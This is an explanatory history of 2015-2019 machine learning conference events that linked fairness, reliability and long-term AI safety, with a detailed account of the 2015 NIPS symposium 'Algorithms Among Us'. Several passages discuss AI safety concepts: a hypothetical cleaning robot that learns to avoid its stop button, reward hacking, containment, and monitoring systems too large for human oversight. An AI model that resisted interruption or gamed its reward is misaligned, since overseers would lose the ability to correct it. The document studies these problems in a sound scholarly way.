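# Workshops and symposia at machine learning conferences that joined societal impact, reliability and long-term AI safety

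## What were these events, and which communities could have met at them?

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers ran several workshops and one symposium on the social effects and technical reliability of machine learning and on the long-term safety of advanced AI. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the events took place at the field's two large general conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS afterwards) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some programmes covered both existing harms, such as discrimination by automated decisions, and the problem of keeping far more capable future systems under human direction.

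Different people worked on those two problems. They had different training, questions and funding, and around 2015 they had little reason to meet.

### Main track, workshops and symposia

The main track of each conference consists of refereed papers. Space was limited at NIPS (2014), which accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions, about a quarter, and ran no parallel sessions. The next year's call for papers listed technical areas from learning theory to brain imaging and hardware (NIPS, 2015). The list included neither fairness nor safety, though NIPS did not present it as complete.

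A workshop was much easier to get into. Any group of researchers could propose one. NIPS (2015) asked for an informal day of seven hours with at most twelve talks recommended, welcomed controversial subjects, and promised to favour workshops that brought together "NIPS insiders and outsiders". ICML (2015) wanted workshops that would "put a spotlight on a nascent topic" or consolidate a recent one. Its workshop chair and conference organisers chose among the proposals, then left format and content to the people who had proposed them. The mix of subjects at a workshop therefore reflects what a few organisers wanted, and is weak evidence about the conference as a whole.

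Workshop places were scarce by 2018, when the conference received 114 proposals and had room for 39 (NeurIPS, 2018). Two members of a nine-person committee scored each proposal, and the committee then spent most of its four hours of meetings on the middle of the ranking. Where several strong proposals covered the same ground, it sometimes accepted the best and encouraged that team to approach the others about working together. The scoring scale, published in advance (NIPS, 2018), gave up to 5 of 34 points for the diversity of organisers and speakers, and only 2 for fit with the rest of the conference. Because this gave applicants good reason to assemble a varied list of people, whether or not they had ever worked together, a mixed programme is weaker evidence of close ties between fields than it looks.

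Workshops appealed to researchers in a young field because they offered a place to publish and an audience of machine learning researchers who were already at the conference. Review was light, and NIPS allowed authors to submit a paper to the main track even after presenting it at a workshop without proceedings. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival, explained in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that it had co-sponsored a workshop in 2016 because such events "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The conference did not pay travel costs for workshop speakers, which left room for outside sponsors.

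Symposia were larger than workshops. NIPS brought the format back in 2015 "as an experiment", with up to three symposia in parallel on the Thursday afternoon and evening, before the workshops began, and space for around 1,200 people (NIPS, 2015). Most workshop rooms the following year held up to 300 (NIPS, 2016). Symposium proposals went to the general chairs, who wanted a single broad, established theme that would interest more of the conference's attendees than one workshop could. From 2018 the organisers merged symposia into the workshop programme.

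### Fairness research

The first FAT/ML workshop met at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Its organisers were Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014) presented the workshop as a response to a White House review of big data from earlier that year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this.

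Their questions were practical. How can a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as good and bad credit risks, stay accurate while losing its discriminatory biases? Which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful? Can anyone test whether a classifier already in use complies with a policy? The speakers came from machine learning, data mining, computational social science, information security, policy and law.

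mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) is a first-hand blog report by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel. Michael Tschantz described an experiment with Anupam Datta that used fresh browsers to simulate male and female users who were otherwise identical. Google showed the simulated men far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Sorelle Friedler explained why deleting race from a hiring model does not help when postcode reveals it, and suggested ranking people within their own group and using only that rank. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records to prove that a decision-maker had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

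All of this concerns systems that were making decisions about people at the time, or could have been within a year or two. O'Neil's report does not discuss more capable future AI, although she missed the opening talks.

The funding of early fairness research is harder to trace. Hardt worked at a corporate laboratory and Barocas at a university. The co-sponsors of a related conference at New York University included an Intel research centre and Microsoft, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*. There is no sign of one dominant donor. The field still grew quickly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes its growth from a few papers a year to a major subfield with its own conference. That conference, FAT*, first met in New York in February 2018, according to FAT* Conference (2018). The NeurIPS workshop chairs considered it a success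 when a field left to form its own conference, but the move also gave fairness researchers less reason to seek workshops at NeurIPS.

### Long-term safety

The other community formed around the argument that machines much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that nobody wanted, and that by then people might be unable to stop them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit less than a year old, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan to discuss such questions. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The institute shared the costs with CSER and with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author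 of the standard AI textbook.

In one session, speakers including Bostrom and Elon Musk discussed the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. They considered what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely, and whether people could contain such a system. But two of the four themed sessions covered much more immediate issues. Economists discussed the labour market, and lawyers and ethicists discussed liability for self-driving cars and the rules for military systems.

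People concerned with long-term safety were already talking about jobs, liability and weapons in January 2015. Discrimination does not appear in any of the session descriptions, and none of the FAT/ML speakers whom O'Neil named three weeks earlier appears in the caption to the conference's group photograph, though the caption may not list everyone who attended. This affects how one should read the later programmes, because an event could cover several near-term concerns without any fairness researchers attending.

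Soon afterwards, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that put its own share at $1,186,000. One project studied how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Others tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, or studied human control over weapons. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions to humans, a topic that would also have suited the FAT/ML programme.

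In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly". Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had worked hard for that change, so this judgement deserves somewhat less weight. The grants are firmer evidence of the change. Within a year, long-term safety had gained wealthy backers, and its proponents had a reason to recruit machine learning researchers.

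### Reliability, which both could claim

Reliability concerns whether a system that has performed well will keep doing so on inputs that are new, shifted or designed to make it fail. A central difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

In her talk at the first FAT/ML workshop, Hanna Wallach repeated Hardt's example of a classifier that has to tell real user names from fake ones. Real names tend to be short and common in one culture and long and unique in another, and most of the training data come from the first. The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* excerpts the talk.

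In an extreme case, with invented figures, the developers train and test the classifier only on names from the first culture, and it is right 99% of the time. On names from the second culture it is right 60% of the time. Once a fifth of the users come from the second culture, overall accuracy falls to 91.2% (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60). A reliability researcher would see a loss of 7.8 points when the inputs changed, while a fairness researcher would see a gap of 39 points between two groups of people. These are the same failure, because the loss is the gap multiplied by the neglected group's share of users (39 × 0.2 = 7.8).

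The two readings lead to different conclusions when the group is small. If one user in a hundred belongs to the second culture, overall accuracy falls by only 0.39 points, which an engineer could easily miss, but the gap between the groups is as wide as before. The readings also differ when there is no shift. In his 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*, Hardt pointed out that an algorithm trained on data with existing social biases is likely to absorb them. Such a system may be reliable, because it performs exactly as it did in testing, and still be unfair.

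Researchers concerned with long-term safety also had reason to study reliability. One of the 2015 grants went to Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for work on learning systems that notice when they are failing to cope with a new situation. A year later, in *CfP*, a call for papers for a NIPS workshop on reliability, Steinhardt (2016) asked how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale "where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". Somebody can correct a nuisance such as a misjudged user name, but the worry about advanced systems is that an error on unfamiliar inputs might come too fast, or matter too much, for anyone to correct it.

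A talk on distribution shift could interest both communities even if its speaker belonged to neither. Reliability is therefore a plausible meeting place, but it also makes it easy to miscount how many people from each community took part.

### Four steps of mixing

"Mixing" can mean very little or a great deal, and it helps to grade it in four steps.

In the shallowest kind of meeting, people from both communities appear on the same programme. A published schedule is enough to show this if each speaker's earlier work makes clear which community they came from. But a schedule shows only what was planned. Speakers fall ill, arrive late or leave after their own talk, and O'Neil, a panellist, missed the first part of a one-day workshop because of cancelled flights.

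Sharing a session is stronger evidence of contact, because the speakers at least have a chance to hear each other. Showing that they shared one requires a timetable listing the members of each session or panel, preferably with a photograph or report confirming that they attended.

In a recorded exchange, someone from one community answers a point made by someone from the other. Only a video, a transcript or a first-hand account can show this, and those are scarce. NIPS had money to film only a limited number of workshops in 2015, and NeurIPS offered no official filming of workshops in 2018. First-hand accounts can also be incomplete. Four days after the FAT/ML workshop, O'Neil said she could not remember everything that had happened on her own panel. The Puerto Rico conference barred the press and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission, so a good argument there between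 a lawyer and a believer in superintelligence could have gone unrecorded.

The deepest step is later joint work, which includes papers with authors from both communities, events they organised together and shared grants. Dates matter because a panel cannot have started a collaboration between two people who had already published together. A joint paper that came later shows cooperation but not its cause, unless its authors credit the event in an acknowledgement or a recollection.

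Most conversation at a workshop goes unrecorded, so the lack of a recorded exchange is almost no evidence that the communities did not talk. Papers are public, so finding no joint papers after years of searching would be much stronger evidence that they did not collaborate.

### The events, 2015 to 2019

- 10 December 2015: Algorithms Among Us, NIPS, Montreal
- 23 June 2016: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML, New York
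- 9 December 2016: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS, Barcelona
- August 2017: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML, Sydney
- 9 December 2017: Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS, Long Beach
- 7 December 2018: Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI, NeurIPS, Montreal
- January 2019: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning (tutorial), FAT*, Atlanta
- 6 May 2019: Safe Machine Learning, International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), New Orleans
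- June 2019: Safe Machine Learning (tutorial), ICML, Long Beach

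## What happened at the 2015 NIPS symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning?

The symposium "Algorithms Among Us" came out of the public argument about superintelligence in 2014. Google had bought DeepMind early that year for a rumoured £400 million. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compared AI to summoning a demon. The comparison seemed ridiculous to researchers whose programs had only recently become good at recognising speech and objects.

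At the banquet after NIPS 2014, a few researchers talked about how the publicity might affect their work. They differed on what the real issues were. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, was concerned about privacy and the use of personal data. But they all agreed that researchers should join the debate, since otherwise somebody else would speak for them.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had become so popular that it might have dominated NIPS 2015, so the planning committee revived the symposium format to give subjects of that size their own place. Adrian Weller of Cambridge, Michael Osborne of Oxford and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London proposed a symposium on machine learning and society, and the committee made it, as "Algorithms Among Us", one of three. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Poster*, the others were the Deep Learning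 Symposium and Brains, Minds and Machines. All three ran at the same time, so anyone who attended the full six hours of "Algorithms Among Us" missed the Deep Learning Symposium.

The organisers' interests explain much of the programme. *NIPS Symposium 2015* (Conn, 2015) gives short biographies of all three. Osborne co-directed an Oxford programme on technology and employment, and newspapers around the world had covered his work on which jobs computers might take over. Shanahan worked on robotics and consciousness, had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina*, and had a book on the technological singularity in press. Weller studied inference in probabilistic models and had previously held senior jobs in trading and investment at Goldman Sachs and elsewhere. None of the biographies mentions work on discrimination.

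The organisers' web page, *Algorithms Among Us*, promised particular attention to "privacy, military robotics, employment, and liability". It also gave a defensive reason for the event: machine learning researchers had to engage with public discourse or become its victims, as the organisers thought had happened in genetic engineering. *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015) is a blog report, apparently by Stephanie Hyland, who was at NIPS for the first time. The blogger was delighted to see the field discussing its effects on society, but thought there was an element of "self preservation" in it.

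That blog report is valuable because the two other detailed accounts come from the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the symposium and had a stake in the debate. Ariel Conn wrote one, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute who helped organise the event, wrote the other. Any concession by a sceptic that Conn or Krakovna reports therefore needs a second source. The blogger's notes can serve as one for the afternoon, but they often don't say who made which point, and they stop at dinner.

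### The programme

CSER's *NIPS 2015* gives the timetable.

| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Overview | Tom Dietterich |
| 15:10 | Economic issues | Erik Brynjolfsson |
| 15:30 | Legal issues | Ian Kerr |
| 15:50 | Panel: near-term issues | Dietterich, Kerr, Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork; moderator Osborne |
| 16:30 | Coffee | |
| 17:00 | Panel: human-level AI, "if, how, and when?" | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich; moderator Shanahan |
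| 18:00 | Dinner | |
| 19:00 | Talk | Nick Bostrom |
| 19:20 | "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI" | Percy Liang |
| 19:40 | Panel: research priorities for beneficial AI | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Richard Mallah, Legg, Dietterich; moderator Weller |
| 21:00 | Close | |

All four advertised topics were near-term concerns, or at least could be. But the near-term part of the programme lasted 90 minutes and the part on human-level AI and its consequences lasted three hours, so the event was rather different from its published description.

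### Jobs

After Dietterich's ten-minute overview, Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, argued that the world was in a "second machine age". Machines in the industrial revolution had replaced muscle power, and computers were now beginning to provide mental power. Earlier machines had mostly made workers more productive, but computers might replace them. He showed graphs of American incomes that the blogger found "horrifying and enraging". Conn reported that Brynjolfsson thought the technology could be highly beneficial, but that skills, organisations and institutions were not keeping up with it.

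Of the near-term subjects, speakers took unemployment most seriously. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was impatient with worries about human-level AI, but he called unemployment "the biggest challenge". LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, answered that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng both replied that technology was now moving much faster. Brynjolfsson accepted that technology had always created jobs as well as destroying them, but he was concerned that nobody could predict which technologies would matter most, or when.

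So the disagreement was mainly about speed. LeCun's historical example shows that a labour market can recover, but not how long recovery takes, and a worker who needs five years to retrain gains little if the new trade disappears in four. Nor does a faster pace alone mean that jobs will disappear more quickly than new ones appear. The panellists discussed paying people to return to education and a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They also worried that an income would not make up for the psychological harm of unemployment.

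Bostrom was unexpectedly cheerful about this last point. He said that aristocrats, children and retired people had always lived without jobs and had filled their time with other things. His examples are relevant to the psychological worry but less so to the economic one, because each group lived on somebody else's labour or its own savings.

These remarks probably did not come from a single conversation, though they read like one because Conn arranged them by subject. According to the timetable, Brynjolfsson sat only on the near-term panel, LeCun and Ng sat only on the later two, and Bostrom did not speak until after dinner. Unless one of them spoke from the floor, the argument about jobs ran through several sessions, with people answering positions whose defenders were no longer on stage. The remarks do show that a near-term concern carried over into the sessions on advanced AI.

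The blogger recorded one question that Conn left out, about how automation would affect developing countries. Someone on the near-term panel pointed out that China had become richer mostly by doing low-skilled work that Western countries no longer did. If machines take over that work, poorer countries may not be able to grow richer in the same way.

### Liability, and who should have the last word

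Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked whether computers can make contracts, and said that apparently they can. Product liability was a harder question. A manufacturer is usually responsible for a defect, but a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a small child, possibly killing its passenger, has no defect because it did what its makers programmed it to do. Kerr discussed *volenti non fit injuria*, the legal principle that someone who willingly takes a risk cannot complain of the resulting harm. It might apply to the passenger if riding in a self-driving car counts as a risky activity, but it would not apply to a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk.

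He then asked what should happen when a medical program and a doctor disagree. Most people's instinct is to trust the doctor, but the program may have a provably better record. Conn reported a more awkward case where the program's results have been inconsistent, the doctor ignores its advice, and the advice turns out to have been right. The doctor's decision may have been reasonable given the information available, but a patient has still been harmed.

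Kerr's question is about human control over a machine that sometimes has better information than its supervisor. Long-term safety researchers ask a similar question about far more capable systems, but Kerr's version has the advantage that courts might soon have to answer it. Bostrom and Legg would have been natural people to ask, but neither was on a panel with Kerr.

### The near-term panel

Osborne's panellists had to say what researchers should do to make AI as beneficial as possible in the near term, according to *Symposium*, Microsoft Research's page for its film of the panel. The brief covered economics, law and data, and "perhaps also military".

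Some of the discussion was about self-driving cars and a question philosophers often ask, which is whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. A panellist objected that real cases are less clear-cut, because the outcome is uncertain and the car has a fraction of a second to act, which may leave no time to consult a human driver. Some speakers warned against both too much regulation and too little, and others wanted research to extend human abilities instead of imitating them. Another comment was that people already forgive many human mistakes in medicine.

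One exchange concerned objective functions, the formulas by which learning systems score their own performance. Training adjusts a system to improve that score. According to *NIPS 2015 by the day*, one panellist, probably Lawrence, said that in ethics nobody knows what the objective function is, and that trying to encode a single system of values may be futile. Another replied that statisticians have robust loss functions, which give sensible results even when the objective is somewhat wrong.

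An invented example shows the limits of that reply. Five nurses rate a patient's pain as 2, 2, 3, 3 and 90, the last being a typing error. A program that minimises the squared error gives the mean, 20, while one that minimises the absolute error gives the median, 3, which the typing error barely affects. Now suppose that three patients would choose a longer life and two would choose a more comfortable one. None of them has made a mistake. A robust method will give the majority's choice, and Lawrence thought no formula could settle whether it should.

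Hospitals have this problem today, and it is also close to the central worry about superintelligence. Liang's talk on specification came about three hours later.

Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist, said people can control what they get out of a machine because they can reprogram it if they dislike or do not understand the results. The two communities could have had a real argument about this claim. It was a fair description of the systems of 2015, but Bostrom's book is largely about why it might stop being true. The only recorded reply is from Conn, who asked at the end of her article how much longer this would be a viable solution.

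### Whether and when human-level AI might come

The second panel had trouble defining its subject from the beginning. Conn reported that LeCun preferred to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence" because he was not sure what it meant. Someone else thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do many different kinds of task, was a crude but useful idea, and that people would recognise it when they saw it. There was also some doubt about whether society needed AGI, since specialised systems already worked very well. The reply was that systems with less hand engineering were beginning to beat carefully built ones at certain tasks.

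Ng's contribution is the best known, though reports of it differ. Earlier in 2015 he had said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) quotes him as saying that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that it was not productive to work on it now. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that at the symposium he spoke instead of overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. The blogger heard him compare working on AGI to working on colonising Alpha Centauri, and forming a committee about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

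The blogger took notes as people spoke, so this version may well be closer to Ng's words. It is also more provocative than Krakovna's, in which Ng makes fun of people who worry about AGI. Here he makes fun of people who were trying to build it, one of whom, Legg of DeepMind, was on the panel.

Ng argued that even superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, cannot forecast more than five years ahead, so longer-term predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that if nobody knows what will happen beyond five years, nobody can rule out AGI in twenty.

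I think the natural reading is that Shanahan had the better of this exchange, though he won less than it might seem.

Ng's comparison with Mars assumes that AGI is very far away, which is itself a long-range prediction of the kind he had just dismissed. But Shanahan's reply doesn't settle how likely AGI is within twenty years, or whether anyone could do useful work on its safety before knowing how it would be built, so Ng's earlier point about productive work still stands. To answer it, someone had to name research worth doing now, which Legg tried to do after dinner.

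LeCun compared progress to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number hidden behind them. He and Ng both thought another "AI winter" was likely, a period of years or decades in which research stalls. Both also stressed unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. LeCun warned against imagining that advanced AI would resemble people. He argued that evolution gave humans the drives that make them harm each other, and he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine.

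Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, came closest to connecting the symposium's two halves. He said people needed to prepare for "better AI" as well as AGI because problems of security and risk had already appeared. On this view, people can start work without first settling when AGI will arrive.

Conn was struck by how often the participants agreed, and wrote that they differed over when to start work on safety but hardly at all over whether to do it. Independent accounts support the most important concession, which was Ng's. Conn quoted him as "actually glad" that others were studying the ethics of AI, and Krakovna reported that he endorsed long-term safety research although it was not his cup of tea. The blogger also noted that Ng did not object to other people working on AGI, which is a slightly different point because it concerns building AGI rather than making it safe.

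However, Conn overstated the panellists' agreement in writing that they all expected AI to advance in small steps and not as a sudden event. The blogger recorded a statement to that effect, but also a minor objection from the panel that people might one day see the turning point as the moment when computers could read open-ended texts on any subject.

### After dinner

Bostrom opened the evening with a twenty-minute talk, which Conn's report did not separate from his remarks on the panel. She reported him as saying that the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than like the steam engine, and that a superintelligent AI would be the last invention people ever had to make. This comparison also undercuts LeCun's argument about jobs. After the steam engine, workers moved to tasks that engines could not do, but if machines become better than people at every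 task, there may be no tasks left for them to move to.

Microsoft Research posted a recording of Liang's talk, "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", in January 2016. Neither Conn nor Krakovna described his argument, but the title refers to a familiar problem. A specification states what a program has to do, so that a programmer can check whether the program works. A programmer can specify sorting in one sentence, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a picture of a cat. Developers supply examples instead, and the system may learn some other feature the examples happen to share.

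Weller's eight-member panel then had 80 minutes to discuss what research is worth starting today if the quest for human-level AI eventually succeeds. Because the question was conditional, Ng and LeCun could answer it without giving up their doubts about timing.

Legg gave the most specific answer. As Krakovna reported, he recommended four kinds of work:

- goal-system stability, or whether a system keeps its original goals as it learns and changes
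- interruptibility, or whether people can stop it
- containment, which means running it where it can do little damage
- formalising thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*, so that researchers can study them mathematically

LeCun's point about instincts did not settle the matter, as the problem of interruptibility shows. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every room it finishes. Each time someone presses the stop button, it misses out on points it would have earned. A robot that learns well may learn to keep away from the button, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. There is no account of Legg or Bostrom raising this with LeCun, who was on the same panel.

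Legg also called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He meant that the dangers were further off than the media usually suggested, but that the research problems were hard and deserved more thought and money.

### The argument over interpretability

Krakovna also described a dispute over interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its results. She was researching interpretability at the time, which may be why she gave the dispute so much space. She did not say which session it arose in, but the three people she named, LeCun, Liang and Dwork, appeared together only on the evening panel.

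The question was whether to accept a less effective system in return for one people can understand. LeCun thought the main benefit of interpretability was robustness. He expected improvements in transfer learning, which applies what a system has learned on one task to another, to provide that robustness without any loss of effectiveness. Liang answered that researchers had to explain to the rest of the world what their systems were doing, and that this mattered more as the systems came into use.

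LeCun's argument works only if people want interpretability for the sake of robustness. A person refused a loan wants to know why, and a guarantee that the system would behave equally well in another city does not explain the refusal. Liang's position was close to the concern with transparency at the first FAT/ML workshop.

LeCun made a better point about decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and have a reputation for being easy to understand. He said they are not always transparent. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has 2<sup>20</sup> end points, more than a million, which is too many for anyone to take in. But any single decision depends on just 20 answers, so an applicant turned down by the tree could follow that decision fairly easily, even if an engineer could not tell how the tree behaves in general. Dwork said the panel needed a clearer definition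 of interpretability before drawing conclusions, and this example suggests she was right.

### How far the communities met

Discrimination was not among the advertised topics, and none of the three accounts mentions anyone raising it, even though it had been a central concern of the FAT/ML workshop that Hardt and Barocas ran at the same conference a year before. Both events listed employment as a topic, but FAT/ML dealt with whether algorithms would treat job applicants fairly, while the symposium dealt with whether there would still be jobs.

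Of the thirteen speakers and panellists, Dwork had the clearest connection with fairness research. In 2011 she, Hardt and several other colleagues had proposed a formal definition of fairness that required a system to treat similar people similarly. She sat on the near-term panel and on the evening panel with Bostrom and Legg, so a founder of fairness research shared a session with leading proponents of long-term safety. But the organisers may have invited her for her mathematical work on privacy, for which she was at least as well known. Privacy was one of the advertised topics and part of the near-term panel's brief. Neither Hardt nor Barocas was on the programme, nor were any of the speakers O'Neil had named at their workshop.

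Dwork may have been a late addition. Conn's announcement doesn't list her as a participant, nor does it list Doshi-Velez, Marcus or Mallah. The announcement is dated the day of the symposium, but it describes a book by Shanahan as due out in August 2015, so at least some of the text was months old. If the list was equally old, the organisers' early plans may have included no fairness researcher. The announcement also mentions a call for posters that would go to the Future of Life Institute's grant holders, among others, but CSER's timetable has no poster session.

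Long-term safety had much stronger institutional ties to the event. The institute co-sponsored it, Krakovna and Conn helped organise it, and Mallah, who also worked for the institute, helped set it up and sat on the evening panel.

The timetable did little to bring the participants together. Kerr, Brynjolfsson, Doshi-Velez and Lawrence were on the programme only until half past four, and Bostrom, Liang and Mallah only from seven onwards. Photographs with Conn's article confirm who sat on the first two panels, but nothing shows who stayed in the audience for the other sessions.

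The argument over interpretability, which both fairness and safety researchers wanted, is the nearest thing to a recorded exchange between the communities. Dwork took part, but she was answering LeCun, a sceptic about long-term risk, and Liang, a machine learning researcher with interests on both sides. Neither Conn nor Krakovna reported any exchange between Dwork and Bostrom or Legg.

Some people at the conference also complained about who was on stage. Hal Daumé III reported in *NIPS 2015 Retrospective* (2015) that Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of data systems, had said diversity at one of the symposia was poor. He did not say which symposium, and thought the same was true of nearly every event at NIPS. At "Algorithms Among Us", two of the thirteen speakers and panellists were women, both on the near-term panel.

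Lawrence found that the symposium was warmly received, but he thought the different fields needed to do more to understand one another's arguments. LeCun had already proposed another meeting, on the future of AI, to be held in New York in January 2016.

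## How did the reliable machine learning workshops of 2016 and 2017 carry long-term safety, and what changed when alignment got its own workshop?

Percy Liang and Adrian Weller both attended the New York meeting in January 2016 and returned to the city in June to run an ICML workshop, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Both held grants from the Future of Life Institute. Liang's was $255,160, for work on systems that detect when the assumptions behind them have failed (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). Weller's was $50,000, for work on AI agents that would police other AI agents, possibly by setting traps for them (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Adrian Weller*).

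Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford sent out the call for papers. The other organisers were Tom Dietterich, who had given the overview at "Algorithms Among Us", and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

In the call, Steinhardt gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples and asked for methods with guarantees, "ensuring AI systems are robust and beneficial in the long run". An engineer could read this as a wish for durable products, but people in long-term safety would have recognised the phrase "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute had used it in an open letter in January 2015, and MIRI was about to use it in the name of a three-week series of talks in Berkeley. The series ended just before ICML began, according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust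 and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*.

The discussion on 23 June was technical. Kumar listed four subjects:

- estimating causes and effects, for instance from medical records
- training classifiers that withstand attacks on their training data or on the inputs they meet in use
- teaching systems to avoid large risks when their model of the world may be wrong
- proving that a system obeys rules about time, such as never entering a junction before the light turns green

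Participants also discussed hiring a "red team" to deliberately corrupt a developer's data. Liang, an organiser reporting to his funder, thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. His praise is weak evidence because of that role, but his list of subjects is specific enough to be useful.

ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) gives the workshop's room and abstract but no speakers. It also shows that Liang helped organise a second workshop that day, on optimisation, and he gave an invited talk at a third, on interpretability, so he must have missed part of this one.

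### How the calls changed

| Event | Organisers | Headings in the call or description |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, June 2016 | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, December 2016 | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang | robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| ICML, August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Smitha Milli | robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
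| NIPS, December 2017 (Aligned Artificial Intelligence) | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan | learning complex rewards, engineering reliable systems, bounded rationality and incomplete information |

In the first call, the organisers wanted tools that would let people judge for themselves whether a system still worked, and step in if it did not. By September 2016 they were asking what to do when a system ran at a scale people could no longer monitor. Steinhardt also added "value learning", which covers how a system can learn what people care about, balance all of it, and act sensibly while still unsure. The two MIRI organisers had left, but in the call the organisers thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for their support.

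The official description in NIPS (2016) was plainer, with four headings and none on value learning. Steinhardt and the other three organisers signed the final call for the Sydney workshop in July 2017. It had seven headings, including one on reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designer never intended. The official description in ICML (2017) was again plainer, listing only robustness, awareness and adaptation.

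Researchers who received the call learned more about the organisers' interest in human values than those who read only the conference booklet. The organisers may have cut parts that could seem controversial from the booklet. But workshop descriptions often come from the original proposal, so they may instead have added headings to the call afterwards.

In Sydney, the organisers put new emphasis on people. They asked how human behaviour affects any guarantee about a system, and what happens if its users make mistakes or are hostile. Suppose a medical program is safe as long as a nurse checks every warning. If it gives 200 warnings a shift and 195 are false, the nurse will probably stop checking, and the guarantee fails even though the software has not changed.

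### What the four headings meant

**Robustness** means coping with inputs that are new, damaged or hostile. Liang's grant proposal gives a present-day example, a self-driving system that performs well in most conditions but arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. The long-term example is a system powerful enough to change its surroundings. The more the system achieves, the less the world resembles its training data, and nobody can collect examples of the changed world in advance.

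**Awareness** means that a system detects when it is in a situation it may not be able to handle. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* describes a car that detects an anomaly, slows down and pulls off the road. Dietterich wanted to set the alarm to catch a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, say 99%. That is hard to guarantee because developers have to set the threshold before they know what the unfamiliar objects will be.

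The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the long-term version, with the example of a system that learns to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. The pictures don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. Even a system that is better than any human on pictures like these may place the boundary between cats and other animals where no human would.

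One of Liang's papers from 2016, which Kumar summarised, suggests a remedy in which the system answers only if every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. "Cats have this shape" and "cats have this shape and are small" both fit the house cats but give different answers for a tiger, so the system declines to answer. Under certain assumptions, including that the correct rule is among those the system considers, its answers are never wrong, but it leaves some questions unanswered, possibly many.

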